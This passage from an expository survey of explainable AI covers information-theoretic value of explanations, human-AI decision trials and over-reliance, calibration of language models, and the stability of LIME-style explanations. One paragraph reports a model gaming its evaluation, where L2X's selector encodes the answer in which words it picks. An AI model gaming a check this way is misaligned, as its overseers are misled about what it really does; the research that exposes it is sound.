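Conclusions about the world need the most care, because a feature that predicts an outcome need not cause it. Carrying a lighter predicts lung cancer because smokers carry lighters. A model can reasonably use this to find people at risk, but giving up the lighter wouldn't lower their risk. Lipton notes that a simple regression might reveal the link between smoking and lung cancer, or between the drug thalidomide and birth defects. Those links are causal, but the regression alone can't distinguish them from the link between lighters and cancer, because an unobserved cause may always lie behind both variables. An explanation can suggest causes for scientists to test in experiments.

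### Measuring the gain in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If an outcome has probability p, the uncertainty about whether it will happen is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a certain outcome has none. Let Y be the outcome, P the model's prediction and E the explanation. The information that the explanation adds is the average amount by which it reduces the uncertainty that remains after the prediction:

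I(Y; E | P) = H(Y | P) − H(Y | P, E)

The information an explanation adds to a prediction is the conditional mutual information between the explanation and the outcome, given the prediction. *InfoGram and Admissible Machine Learning* (2021) calls the same quantity "net-predictive information".

Suppose a model gives many patients a 0.7 probability of infection, and 70 percent of them are infected. The explanation splits them into two groups of equal size, with infection rates of 90 percent and 50 percent.

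- Uncertainty with the prediction alone: H(0.7) = 0.881 bits
- Average uncertainty with the explanation: ½ × H(0.9) + ½ × H(0.5) = ½ × 0.469 + ½ × 1 = 0.735 bits
- Information added by the explanation: about 0.147 bits (from the unrounded figures), or a sixth of the original uncertainty

Whether those 0.147 bits improve a decision depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A doctor who only wants to be right as often as possible should assume that all these patients are infected, with or without the explanation, and will be right about 70 percent of them. But suppose that treating a healthy patient does two units of harm and leaving an infected one untreated does one. Treating everybody then does an average of 0.6 units of harm per patient, while treating only the group with a 90 percent chance of infection does 0.35.

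The 0.147 bits must come either from information in the inputs that the model did not use or from information the person contributes. If the model already makes the best possible use of its inputs, no explanation computed from those inputs can separate patients with the same prediction, because the model would already have used any difference between them.

To see how a person can contribute, suppose that a certain drug raises a blood marker of infection and also makes shadows on a scan fainter. The doctor knows which patients take the drug, but the model does not. The explanation reveals whether the prediction of 0.7 rests mainly on a raised marker or on a faint shadow. If the four groups below are equally large, the true shares of infected patients might be these:

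| Reason for the prediction | Patient takes the drug | Patient does not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Raised marker | 50% | 90% |
| Faint shadow | 90% | 50% |

A doctor who knows only the reason or only about the drug is still at 70 percent, while one who knows both gains the full 0.147 bits. The value of an explanation therefore depends on what its reader already knows, and the formula should condition on that too. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) does this when choosing explanations, but it maximises information about the model's prediction rather than the true outcome.

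### Choosing features and scoring written reasons

The L2X method also uses mutual information with the model's output. In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) trained one network to select a fixed number of features in each case and a second to reproduce the original model's output from those features alone. They trained the two together so that the first learned to select the most informative features. Once trained, L2X explains each case in a single pass, whereas LIME and a common version of SHAP run the original model thousands of times per explanation.

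The researchers tried L2X on a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90 percent accuracy. When they blanked out all but ten selected words of each review, which averaged 231 words, the network still gave its original answer for about 91 percent of the reviews. People who saw only those ten words agreed with the network 84.4 percent of the time, about as often as people who had read whole reviews (83.3 percent). In a separate test with a different kind of network, people who saw one selected sentence agreed with that network 77.4 percent of the time.

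These figures measure information about the model. If the network mistakes a hostile review for a friendly one, L2X looks for the words that best predict the mistake. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) describe a flaw in training the two networks together. The selection itself can become a code for the answer. The first network could, for example, select the word "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. The second network would learn the code and score very well, although a reader could not judge the review from either word. Jethani and colleagues detect such codes with a separate predictor that learns to work from any subset of the features.

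For explanations in words, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, proposed a score for how much new information a written rationale contains. They compare it with a vacuous rationale that merely joins the question and the answer. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", the vacuous version is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator". One language model estimates the probability of the answer from the vacuous sentence alone, and another from the vacuous sentence and the rationale together:

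REV = log(probability with the rationale) − log(probability with the vacuous sentence only)

If the rationale raises the probability of the answer from 0.6 to 0.9, the REV score is log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.6), or about 0.58 bits. A rationale that adds nothing scores zero, and one that points to a different answer scores below zero. On a set of common-sense questions, REV gave low scores to vacuous rationales, while two older measures gave them high scores because they checked only whether a rationale helps to predict the answer. But a rationale for a wrong answer can still get a high REV score if it supports that answer with new material, so a high score doesn't mean the answer is right.

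### Information that people cannot use

An encrypted diagnosis contains everything the original does, but a doctor without the key learns nothing from it. Ordinary mutual information doesn't capture this difference because its definition puts no limit on the reader's ability. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) counts only the information that a chosen class of predictors can extract. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives the example of linear predictors, which can use little of the information in a highly nonlinear representation. REV builds on this theory, but its reader is the language model T5, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a hurried doctor would learn anything.

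People's limits are also why explanations can help at all. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an ideal reasoner who already has the inputs and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. If she has all the model's inputs, she doesn't need the prediction either. People overlook things, so an arrow pointing at a shadow can help a doctor even though the shadow was already in the image.

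Guo and colleagues therefore propose measuring how much anyone could gain from the available information, how much of that gain people's own decisions already capture, and how much an explanation improves decisions in a trial. They estimated the first quantity for a decision about biopsies based on chest X-rays. The payoff was 1 for a biopsy on a sick patient, 0 for a biopsy on a healthy one and 0.5 for no biopsy. Ideal use of the information would raise the average payoff by about 0.12, or roughly a quarter, over the best decision made without it. An ideal reasoner would gain much less from the explanations alone. Examples of similar patients gave a larger gain than LIME or SHAP scores, but doctors would still have to get most of the benefit from the patient's data.

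### Do people and AI decide better together?

By 2020, several experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in almost all of these experiments the AI alone would have done even better. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 51 percent accuracy alone and 75 percent with the AI, but the AI alone reached 87 percent. When the AI is more accurate than people, an explanation that simply persuades them to follow its advice looks like a success.

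Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations can make a person and an AI more accurate together than either is alone. They recruited 1,626 online workers, about 100 per condition, and chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The AI was right on 84 percent of the beer and book reviews and 65 percent of the questions from a law school admission test. When people saw the AI's answer and its predicted probability, the teams did better than either member alone on all three tasks. On beer reviews, teams reached 89 percent, compared with 82 percent for people alone.

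Explanations did not significantly improve on this. People were 88 percent accurate on beer reviews when the words behind the AI's answer were highlighted, and explanations written by a human expert did not help significantly more than the AI's own. On beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. On book reviews, explanations also helped when the AI was wrong. Most of its mistakes there were on reviews that people found easy, which may have taught them to be suspicious of it.

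*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results). But they did worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison.

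Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since used AI agents to repeat the exercise for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. The averages are similar, at 0.53 against people alone and, in the 171 results that allow the comparison, −0.35 against whichever of the person or the AI does better alone. Unlike in the earlier analysis, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. The analysis is exploratory, and experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. People also may not have judged the advice any better, because where the AI is more accurate than they are, following it more often is enough to improve on working alone.

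### When explanations make wrong advice persuasive

Recent trials show how explanations can cause over-reliance, which means following wrong advice. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with help from an AI that used photographs and technical specifications. Explanations made people follow the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not make them better at telling right advice from wrong. Decisions still improved overall because the AI was right three times out of four. Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and the specifications. They followed the AI more when the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not make the AI more likely to be right.

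Doctors are susceptible too. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians were right in 70.8 percent of cases on their own and 82.6 percent with a language model. When they were wrong at first, they adopted correct advice 34 percent of the time without a supporting citation and 77 percent with one. When they were right at first, they resisted wrong advice 92 percent of the time without a citation and 35 percent with one. The cited and uncited answers may have differed in other ways, but physicians seem to have treated a citation as a reason to agree whether or not the answer was right.

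A review of 51 studies, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found only six that explicitly tested how explanations affect safety, for instance by including cases that the AI got wrong. The two that found a benefit had both added a safeguard, such as contrasting explanations. In another of the six, clinicians accepted 86 percent of deliberately wrong classifications. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* describes a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias.

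According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), contrastive explanations, which also present the case for the alternative, reduce over-reliance but make people reject more good advice. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer can also help, because they over-rely on it partly to avoid the effort of checking. Offering several answers may not be enough. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw the AI's top two answers to 122 questions on which it was unsure. They became much more accurate on the questions the AI got right, but not on those it got wrong.

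### Trials in which explanations helped

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports the most encouraging large trial. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave each radiologist 20 cases. One group worked without AI. The other three saw output from GPT-4: one group saw only a diagnosis, one saw a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and one saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95 percent confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2).

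The reasoning did not noticeably increase over-reliance. Radiologists who saw it accepted about 30 percent of the wrong diagnoses, a share similar to that of radiologists who saw only a diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the list of five accepted its first diagnosis 63 to 80 percent of the time when it was wrong.

Part of the benefit may have come from better diagnoses, since GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 percent when it only gave an answer. The benefit remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all the formats were right or all were wrong, they found no significant effect of the reasoning. They point out that this restriction also removes the cases in which AI support made a larger difference. The trial is good evidence that a diagnosis presented with step-by-step reasoning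 helps, but weaker evidence that the benefit comes from reading the reasoning.

Smaller pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* found that dose recommendations alone hardly helped clinicians, while recommendations with reasonable explanations made them significantly more accurate. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* reports that explanations of wrong predictions sometimes led people to the right answer, even when they had also been wrong on their own, apparently because the explanation made them reconsider.

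Results also depend on the user's expertise. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study in which less experienced clinicians benefited the most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. In skin diagnosis, according to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), explanations made lay people more inclined to defer to the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its mistakes. These findings are compatible because a novice improves by following an AI that is more accurate than she is, but needs some knowledge of her own to notice when it is wrong.

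### When a less accurate model leads to better decisions

If a person will make the final decision, the most accurate model is not always the most useful. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that usefulness depends on the joint value of the AI's information and the person's.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, tested this idea with 421 people who estimated house prices, first alone and then with a model's help. People saw six features of each house, but the researchers had disguised two of them so that they meant little to people. One model used only the four readable features. The other used all six, with enough random noise added to make it about as accurate as the first. The six-feature model reduced people's average error by 6.2 percentage points and the four-feature model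 by 6.0, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

The difference grew to 6.9 against 5.3 points when the explanation also highlighted the features that gave the model information people lacked. Ordinary SHAP scores did no better than no explanation. The researchers built the gap in knowledge into the task, so this is a proof of concept. The study also compared models of equal accuracy, so it doesn't show how much accuracy would be worth giving up.

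A simple calculation shows what that depends on. Let a be the model's accuracy, k the share of its right answers that the person keeps, and c the share of its wrong answers that she corrects:

final accuracy = a × k + (1 − a) × c

Suppose a doctor can choose between a black box that is right 85 percent of the time and a readable model that is right 80 percent. She has no basis for questioning the black box's predictions, so she always follows them.

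| Invented example | Model's accuracy | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box, always followed | 85% | 100% | 0% | 85% |
| Readable model, doctor with extra knowledge | 80% | 98% | 45% | 87.4% |
| Readable model, doctor without it | 80% | 90% | 10% | 74% |

With the readable model, the informed doctor corrects errors in 9 percent of all cases and changes right answers to wrong ones in 1.6 percent. The net gain of 7.4 points exceeds the 5 points of accuracy she gave up. This requires her to have relevant knowledge that the model lacks, such as who takes the drug that distorts the blood marker, and the explanation must show her where that knowledge applies. Without such knowledge, she can only guess which answers to override, and she would do better to follow the more accurate model.

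The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled fit this condition. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46), but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one study, an AI that classified 73 percent of bird photographs correctly helped people improve from 81 to 90 percent. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the help of an AI that scored 73 percent by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement.

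Even a doctor with extra knowledge may not need a less accurate model to use it. If the hospital can record who takes the drug, a developer can add that feature to the black box. The hospital can also pool independent judgements from doctors and models. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI models did better than groups of only people or only models, because their different errors cancelled out. The case for giving up accuracy is therefore strongest where the doctor's knowledge is hard to record in advance and matters only in some cases, which she needs the explanation to recognise.

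## Confidence: how stable and how sure a model and its explanations are

A doctor who is deciding whether to override a model needs to know how likely the model is to be wrong about this patient. She also needs to know whether the prediction and the reasons for it would survive if somebody repeated the work, because there is no point in arguing with a reason that came about by chance. Both needs belong to the goal of confidence in Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' sense. It covers three properties, and a model that has one of them may lack the others:

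- **Calibration.** Predicted probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Of the patients to whom the model gives a 0.7 probability of infection, about 70 percent are infected.
- **Stability of the model.** If the developer retrains the model on slightly different records, the same patient still gets a probability of about 0.7.
- **Stability of the explanation.** If a laboratory value changes by a rounding error, or the software repeats the explanation with a new random seed (the number that determines a program's random draws), the same features still come out as important.

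A user's feeling of confidence is separate from the model's confidence and stability, since a person can feel sure of a model that is badly calibrated and unstable. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports an experiment in which people who had help from an AI felt slightly more confident in their decisions than people who had none, but there was no evidence that explanations increased their confidence further. Participants tended to be right more often when they felt more confident, but this finding is about the participants rather than the model.

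### Measuring calibration

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability p,

P(answer is right | predicted probability = p) = p

No finite test set can check every value of p. Researchers therefore sort the predictions into bins, such as all those between 0.8 and 0.9, and compare the share of right answers in each bin with the average predicted probability there. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

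ECE = Σ (predictions in bin ÷ all predictions) × |accuracy in bin − average predicted probability in bin|

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at 0.9, of which 75 are right, and 100 at 0.6, of which 60 are right.

- Gap at 0.9: |0.75 − 0.90| = 0.15
- Gap at 0.6: |0.60 − 0.60| = 0
- ECE: ½ × 0.15 + ½ × 0 = 0.075

The ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. If 75 of the second hundred had also been right, the model would be overconfident by 0.15 in one bin and underconfident by 0.15 in the other. The ECE would be 0.15, but with all 200 predictions in one wide bin it would be zero. For this reason, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) prefers the Brier score, which needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better.

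A low ECE also doesn't mean the probabilities are useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can reach an ECE of zero by giving every answer the same probability, equal to its overall accuracy. The table applies this to the 200 predictions above, 135 of which were right. The last column measures how well the probabilities separate right answers (the positive cases) from wrong ones.

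| Predicted probabilities | ECE | Brier score | AUC for right against wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (original) | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.59 |
| 0.75 and 0.6 (corrected) | 0 | 0.214 | 0.59 |
| 0.675 for every answer | 0 | 0.219 | 0.50 |

The constant probability scores perfectly on ECE and has a better Brier score than the original model, but it doesn't help a doctor decide which answers to check.

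### Are accurate models well calibrated?

In 2017, modern neural networks seemed to be poorly calibrated, meaning that their predicted probabilities did not match how often they were right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared an old design with 5 layers and a newer one with 110 on the task of sorting small photographs into 100 classes. The old network's average predicted probability was close to its accuracy. The newer network was more accurate, but its probabilities were much too high. In further tests, making a network deeper or wider lowered its error rate but worsened its calibration.

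Guo and colleagues suggest how large networks become overconfident, but they don't claim to have proved the cause. Training lowers a loss, which falls as the network gives the correct labels more probability. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss by raising the probabilities of those answers, and the network's probabilities for new examples end up too high. During one stage of training, the 110-layer network's error rate on test images fell from 29 to 27 percent while the loss on those images got worse.

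A developer can often correct the probabilities afterwards. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a single number T, which the developer chooses using held-out data. With two possible answers, this means dividing the log odds by T. If T is 2, a probability of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1), which is the right correction for the model in the worked example. But the same T also turns 0.6, which was already right, into 0.55, so the ECE falls to about 0.025 rather than zero. The highest score stays the highest, so the accuracy of the answers does not change, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes. A more accurate network may start out with worse probabilities, but correcting them need not reduce its accuracy.

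One way to test a language model's calibration is to ask it for the probability that each of its answers is right, then compare those probabilities with its accuracy. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this with 11 models from 2024 and 2025 in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. The models' average stated confidence was 88 percent, but only 79 percent of their answers were right. They were overconfident on hard tests, such as logic questions for law school applicants, and underconfident on easy ones, such as science trivia. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

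To vary only the difficulty, Michael and colleagues told each model a person's sex and an age the person had reached, and asked it to guess the age at death. The model also had to state the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, which the researchers could check against American life tables. The five models marketed as reasoning models scored 54.2 percent and the six ordinary chat models 52.8 percent. Perfect use of the life tables would have scored 56.8 percent. The calibration errors of the two groups were 0.037 and 0.150, so models that are almost equally accurate can differ greatly in how well they estimate their own accuracy. When a guess had to be within one year, the models on average gave it a 34.2 percent chance of being right, but the true chance was 9.6 percent.

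ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 slightly newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 200 multiple-choice questions that they had kept private. Some had answers that almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A person who picks one of the four options at random and states a probability of 25 percent has an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same generation. The paper concludes that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but this rests on very little, since the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, shared the best Brier score of 0.103 with Claude Opus 4.6.

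In the same study, a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question answered 70.5 percent correctly, compared with 82.7 percent for Gemini, but had almost the same Brier score as Gemini (0.105). Wrong answers raise the Brier score, so the volunteer's probabilities must have been a better guide than Gemini's to which answers were right.

Larger models may look better calibrated only because they are right more often. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found that the median probability small models gave for their answers was between 0.80 and 1.00 on every test, whatever the model's size. Accuracy rose with size toward this nearly fixed level, so the calibration error shrank. A model like this will be overconfident on any test that is hard enough for it, which would also produce the hard-easy effect.

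Calibration on one task is a poor guide to calibration on another. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), Olmo-3-7B-Instruct had an expected calibration error of 0.01 on school mathematics and 0.38 on short factual questions. The study compared the stated probability with the model's ability to answer the question, not with the correctness of one particular answer. Isotonic regression, which replaces each probability with the frequency observed at that level while preserving the order of the probabilities, reduced the error on the factual questions to 0.01 as well. But the correction has to be fitted on similar questions. For one model in the *Provable Limits* study, the best temperature was 0.97 on science questions and 8.94 on a test whose wrong options are meant to mislead. A hospital that adopts a model should therefore recalibrate it on data from its own patients.

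A language model's internal values may be a better guide to whether its answer is right than the probability it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models contain well-calibrated information about whether they are right, which can be read from a simple weighted sum of their internal values. The stated probability depends on an almost unrelated combination of those values. The researchers used this finding to steer the stated probability towards the internal estimate, which substantially reduced the calibration error.

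### When a model guesses instead of declining

A language model can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. The AA-Omniscience test measures how often models guess when they don't know the answer to a factual question. The guessing rate (the testers call it the hallucination rate) is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model didn't answer correctly:

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions declined)

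The rates of leading models differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), an October article by an independent testing firm, gives 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The firm's November article, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), gives 59 percent for the new GPT-6.2 Astra, which nevertheless ranked second in the firm's overall index, well above Gemini 4 Argon.

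The index mostly measures other abilities, such as coding and scientific work, which helps explain the ranking. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10 percent and avoiding guesses only 5 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra also had the second-highest accuracy on the test, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and above Carbon's 58 percent. Even so, it may have given wrong answers to as many as 25 of every 100 questions (59 percent of the 42 or fewer it didn't get right), compared with about 5 for Carbon and about 2 for Argon.

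A model that knows more does not always guess less. Carbon answered 10 more questions in every 100 correctly than Argon, but it also gave two or three more wrong answers. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A low guessing rate does not by itself prove that a model is good, since a model that declines every question has a rate of zero. The rate does not measure calibration either, because a model that guesses and gives its guess a 20 percent chance of being right may be perfectly calibrated.

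If the user acts on an answer only when its predicted probability is high enough, one can put accuracy and calibration into a single score. Artificial Analysis (2026) does this for "decision models", which choose from fixed options and give a probability for each. The score is

50 × (1 + accuracy − Brier score)

This equals the average payoff over every threshold at which the user might hand the question to a person instead. On a test that required 15 correct answers about each document, a model called Clef got 36 percent of the documents right and another called Celeris got 24 percent. But Celeris had the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.27. By this measure, its better calibration made up for getting a third fewer documents right, and both models scored 54.5.

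### A model that changes when retrained

A well-calibrated model can still give a patient an arbitrary prediction. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have an infection, and two blood tests are each right 80 percent of the time for infected and healthy patients alike, with independent errors. The developer wants a very simple rule and lets the training procedure pick one test. Test A looks slightly better on one sample of records, and test B looks slightly better on another. Both resulting models assign a 0.8 probability of infection to patients who test positive and 0.2 to those who test negative. Both are perfectly calibrated and right 80 percent of the time.

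The two tests disagree for 32 percent of patients (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). For these patients, retraining changes a probability of 0.8 to 0.2 or the reverse. The explanation changes to the other test for every patient. Neither the accuracy nor the calibration error shows these changes, and the same data often support many equally good models with different explanations. To detect this instability, the developer has to retrain the model many times on random samples of the records and measure how much each patient's prediction changes.

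A model that uses both tests would give these patients a probability of 0.5, which is their true chance of infection. It would still be right only 80 percent of the time, because it could only guess for these patients. But its predictions would be stable, and the doctor could see which patients need another examination. The simplest model in this example is as accurate, but it gives the doctor less confidence in its predictions.

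Rewording a question may also change a model's prediction. The same decision models were given questions with reordered options, swapped labels or an added "not". Artificial Analysis found that Clef gave the same answer in every version for 67 percent of the questions and Mammoth 27B for 99 percent. However, Mammoth's consistency came largely from declining to answer.

### An explanation that changes with the input

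Two patients with nearly the same records and nearly the same prediction should get similar explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure this by the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input. If E(x) is the list of scores that an explanation gives to the features of case x, the instability at x is

L(x) = max ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ÷ ‖x − x′‖

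where the maximum is over all cases x′ within a small distance of x, and the double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. Suppose an explanation scores temperature 0.6 and age 0.1, and a change of 0.1 in the rescaled temperature alters those scores to 0.3 and 0.5. The scores have moved by √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so L is at least 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5. No value of L is ideal for every purpose, and the measure mainly serves to compare methods.

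Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the neighbouring input that changed the explanation most. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network were quite different for neighbouring inputs. They also altered a photograph of a dog almost imperceptibly. The network's probability for the breed went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the saliency map looked remarkably different. Methods that change the input, such as LIME, were generally less stable than methods that calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel.

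### Why LIME varies from run to run

LIME can give different explanations for the same input. It creates randomly altered versions of the input, records the black box's prediction for each, and fits a small linear model to these predictions, with versions close to the original counting for more. A second run generates different versions, so the features can get different weights.

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) adds a margin of error, like a poll's, to LIME's weights. Its method, BayesLIME, calculates how probable different values of each weight are, given the black box's predictions for the altered versions. It returns a central estimate, the same as LIME's, and a range that contains the weight with, say, 95 percent probability. In a case from COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, the ranges of several features overlapped with 100 altered versions,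 so it was unclear which feature mattered most. With 2,000 versions, the defendant's sex clearly mattered most.

Slack and colleagues also derive a formula for how many versions one needs:

number of versions ≈ 4s² ÷ (π × (W ÷ z)²)

Here s² is the average squared error of the linear imitation, π is the average closeness weight of the altered versions, W is the desired margin on each feature's weight, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent probability. If s² is 0.05 and π is 0.5, a margin of 0.1 requires about 154 versions. Halving the margin quadruples the number to about 615. In the researchers' experiments, explanations from their methods were on average 53 percent more stable than those of LIME and SHAP.

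Drawing more samples removes only the uncertainty that comes from sampling. If the black box curves sharply near the case, no straight line fits it well, and Slack and colleagues show that this error remains however many samples one draws. Their method estimates it separately. A narrow range means that LIME would give almost the same answer again, but a doctor should still check how well that answer fits the black box. The range also does not show what would happen if the developer retrained the black box.

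### Stability is not enough

An explanation that gives every patient the same scores has an L of zero and never varies between runs, so it is perfectly stable, but it gives no information about any individual patient. Stability is therefore useful only when the explanation is also faithful to the model, because otherwise a developer could achieve it by making explanations vaguer.

Smoothing methods carry a mild form of this risk. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that for SmoothGrad, which averages the sensitivity of the output over many noisy copies of the input, and for a variant of LIME, L is at most

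steepest slope of the model ÷ (2σ)

where σ is the spread of the noise. Doubling the spread halves this limit. But the explanation then describes the model's average behaviour over a wider area, so it may miss what happens close to this patient.

How stable an explanation should be also depends on the model. If a tiny change in the input makes a network rely on different pixels, an accurate explanation has to change too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that a developer looking for faults may want to see such erratic behaviour, while someone using the model to learn about the world needs to know which features it consistently relies on. An unstable explanation may therefore result from a flawed explanation method or accurately reflect an unstable model, and one can tell which only by examining the model's own predictions.

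### Showing users a probability or an explanation

To help people decide when to rely on a model, showing its predicted probability may be more useful than explaining its prediction. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) compared the two in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. Participants read eight facts about a person from the 1994 American census, such as age and occupation, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They could then keep their own prediction or switch to the model's.

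In the first experiment, half of the 72 participants saw the model's predicted probability, phrased as "correct 8 times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one". The researchers had checked that these probabilities were well calibrated. Participants who saw them switched to the model's prediction much more often when its probability was above 80 percent, while the others switched about equally often at every level.

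A second experiment replaced the probability with a bar chart of how much each fact had contributed to the prediction. Zhang and colleagues thought this might also help, because no bar would stand out in an uncertain case. But people who saw the chart relied on the model about equally at every level of confidence, as did people who saw neither the chart nor the probability. Each of the three groups had only nine people, and the researchers recruited the chart group separately. The advantage of the probability over the chart was statistically significant, but an experiment this small could easily have missed a modest benefit of the chart.

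Neither display made the final decisions more accurate. The model was right in 75 percent of cases and people on their own in about 65 percent, and people did worse than the model at every level of predicted probability. Knowing when the model was unsure helped them little because they found the same cases hard. Teams did better in the larger experiments by Bansal and colleagues, where people were about as accurate as the AI. A doctor can use a calibrated probability to see which predictions to doubt, but it improves her decisions only if she, or somebody she can ask, does better than the model on those patients.

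## Where the belief in a trade-off came from, and when theory supports it

A doctor who wants to know where a model will fail, what its answers are based on and how sure she can be of them might ask for a model she can understand. Many researchers would warn her that such a model makes more mistakes. *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (Breiman, 2001) contains an influential version of this warning. Leo Breiman, a statistician who worked on both decision trees and random forests, which combine the predictions of many trees, wrote that accuracy and simplicity conflict in prediction. He treated simplicity and interpretability as the same thing.

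### Breiman's claim and Hoadley's reply

Breiman complained that his fellow statisticians assumed that a simple formula, such as a linear model, had produced their data, and rarely measured how well the formula predicted new cases. He wanted them to aim for accuracy first and try to understand the model afterwards.

Breiman knew that replacing a single decision tree with a random forest meant giving up interpretability. In the late 1970s he had studied delays in Colorado's criminal courts and explained the resulting tree to the state's judges. One branch separated out District N, where cases took longer, and Breiman overheard one judge tell another that he had always known the people there were slow. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. He gave forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because nobody can make sense of the votes of 100 trees.

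To support the grades for prediction, he compared single trees with forests on ten datasets. The forest made fewer errors on all of them, including these five:

| Dataset | Features | Errors, single tree | Errors, forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Soybean | 35 | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| Letters | 16 | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 256 | 17.1% | 6.2% |

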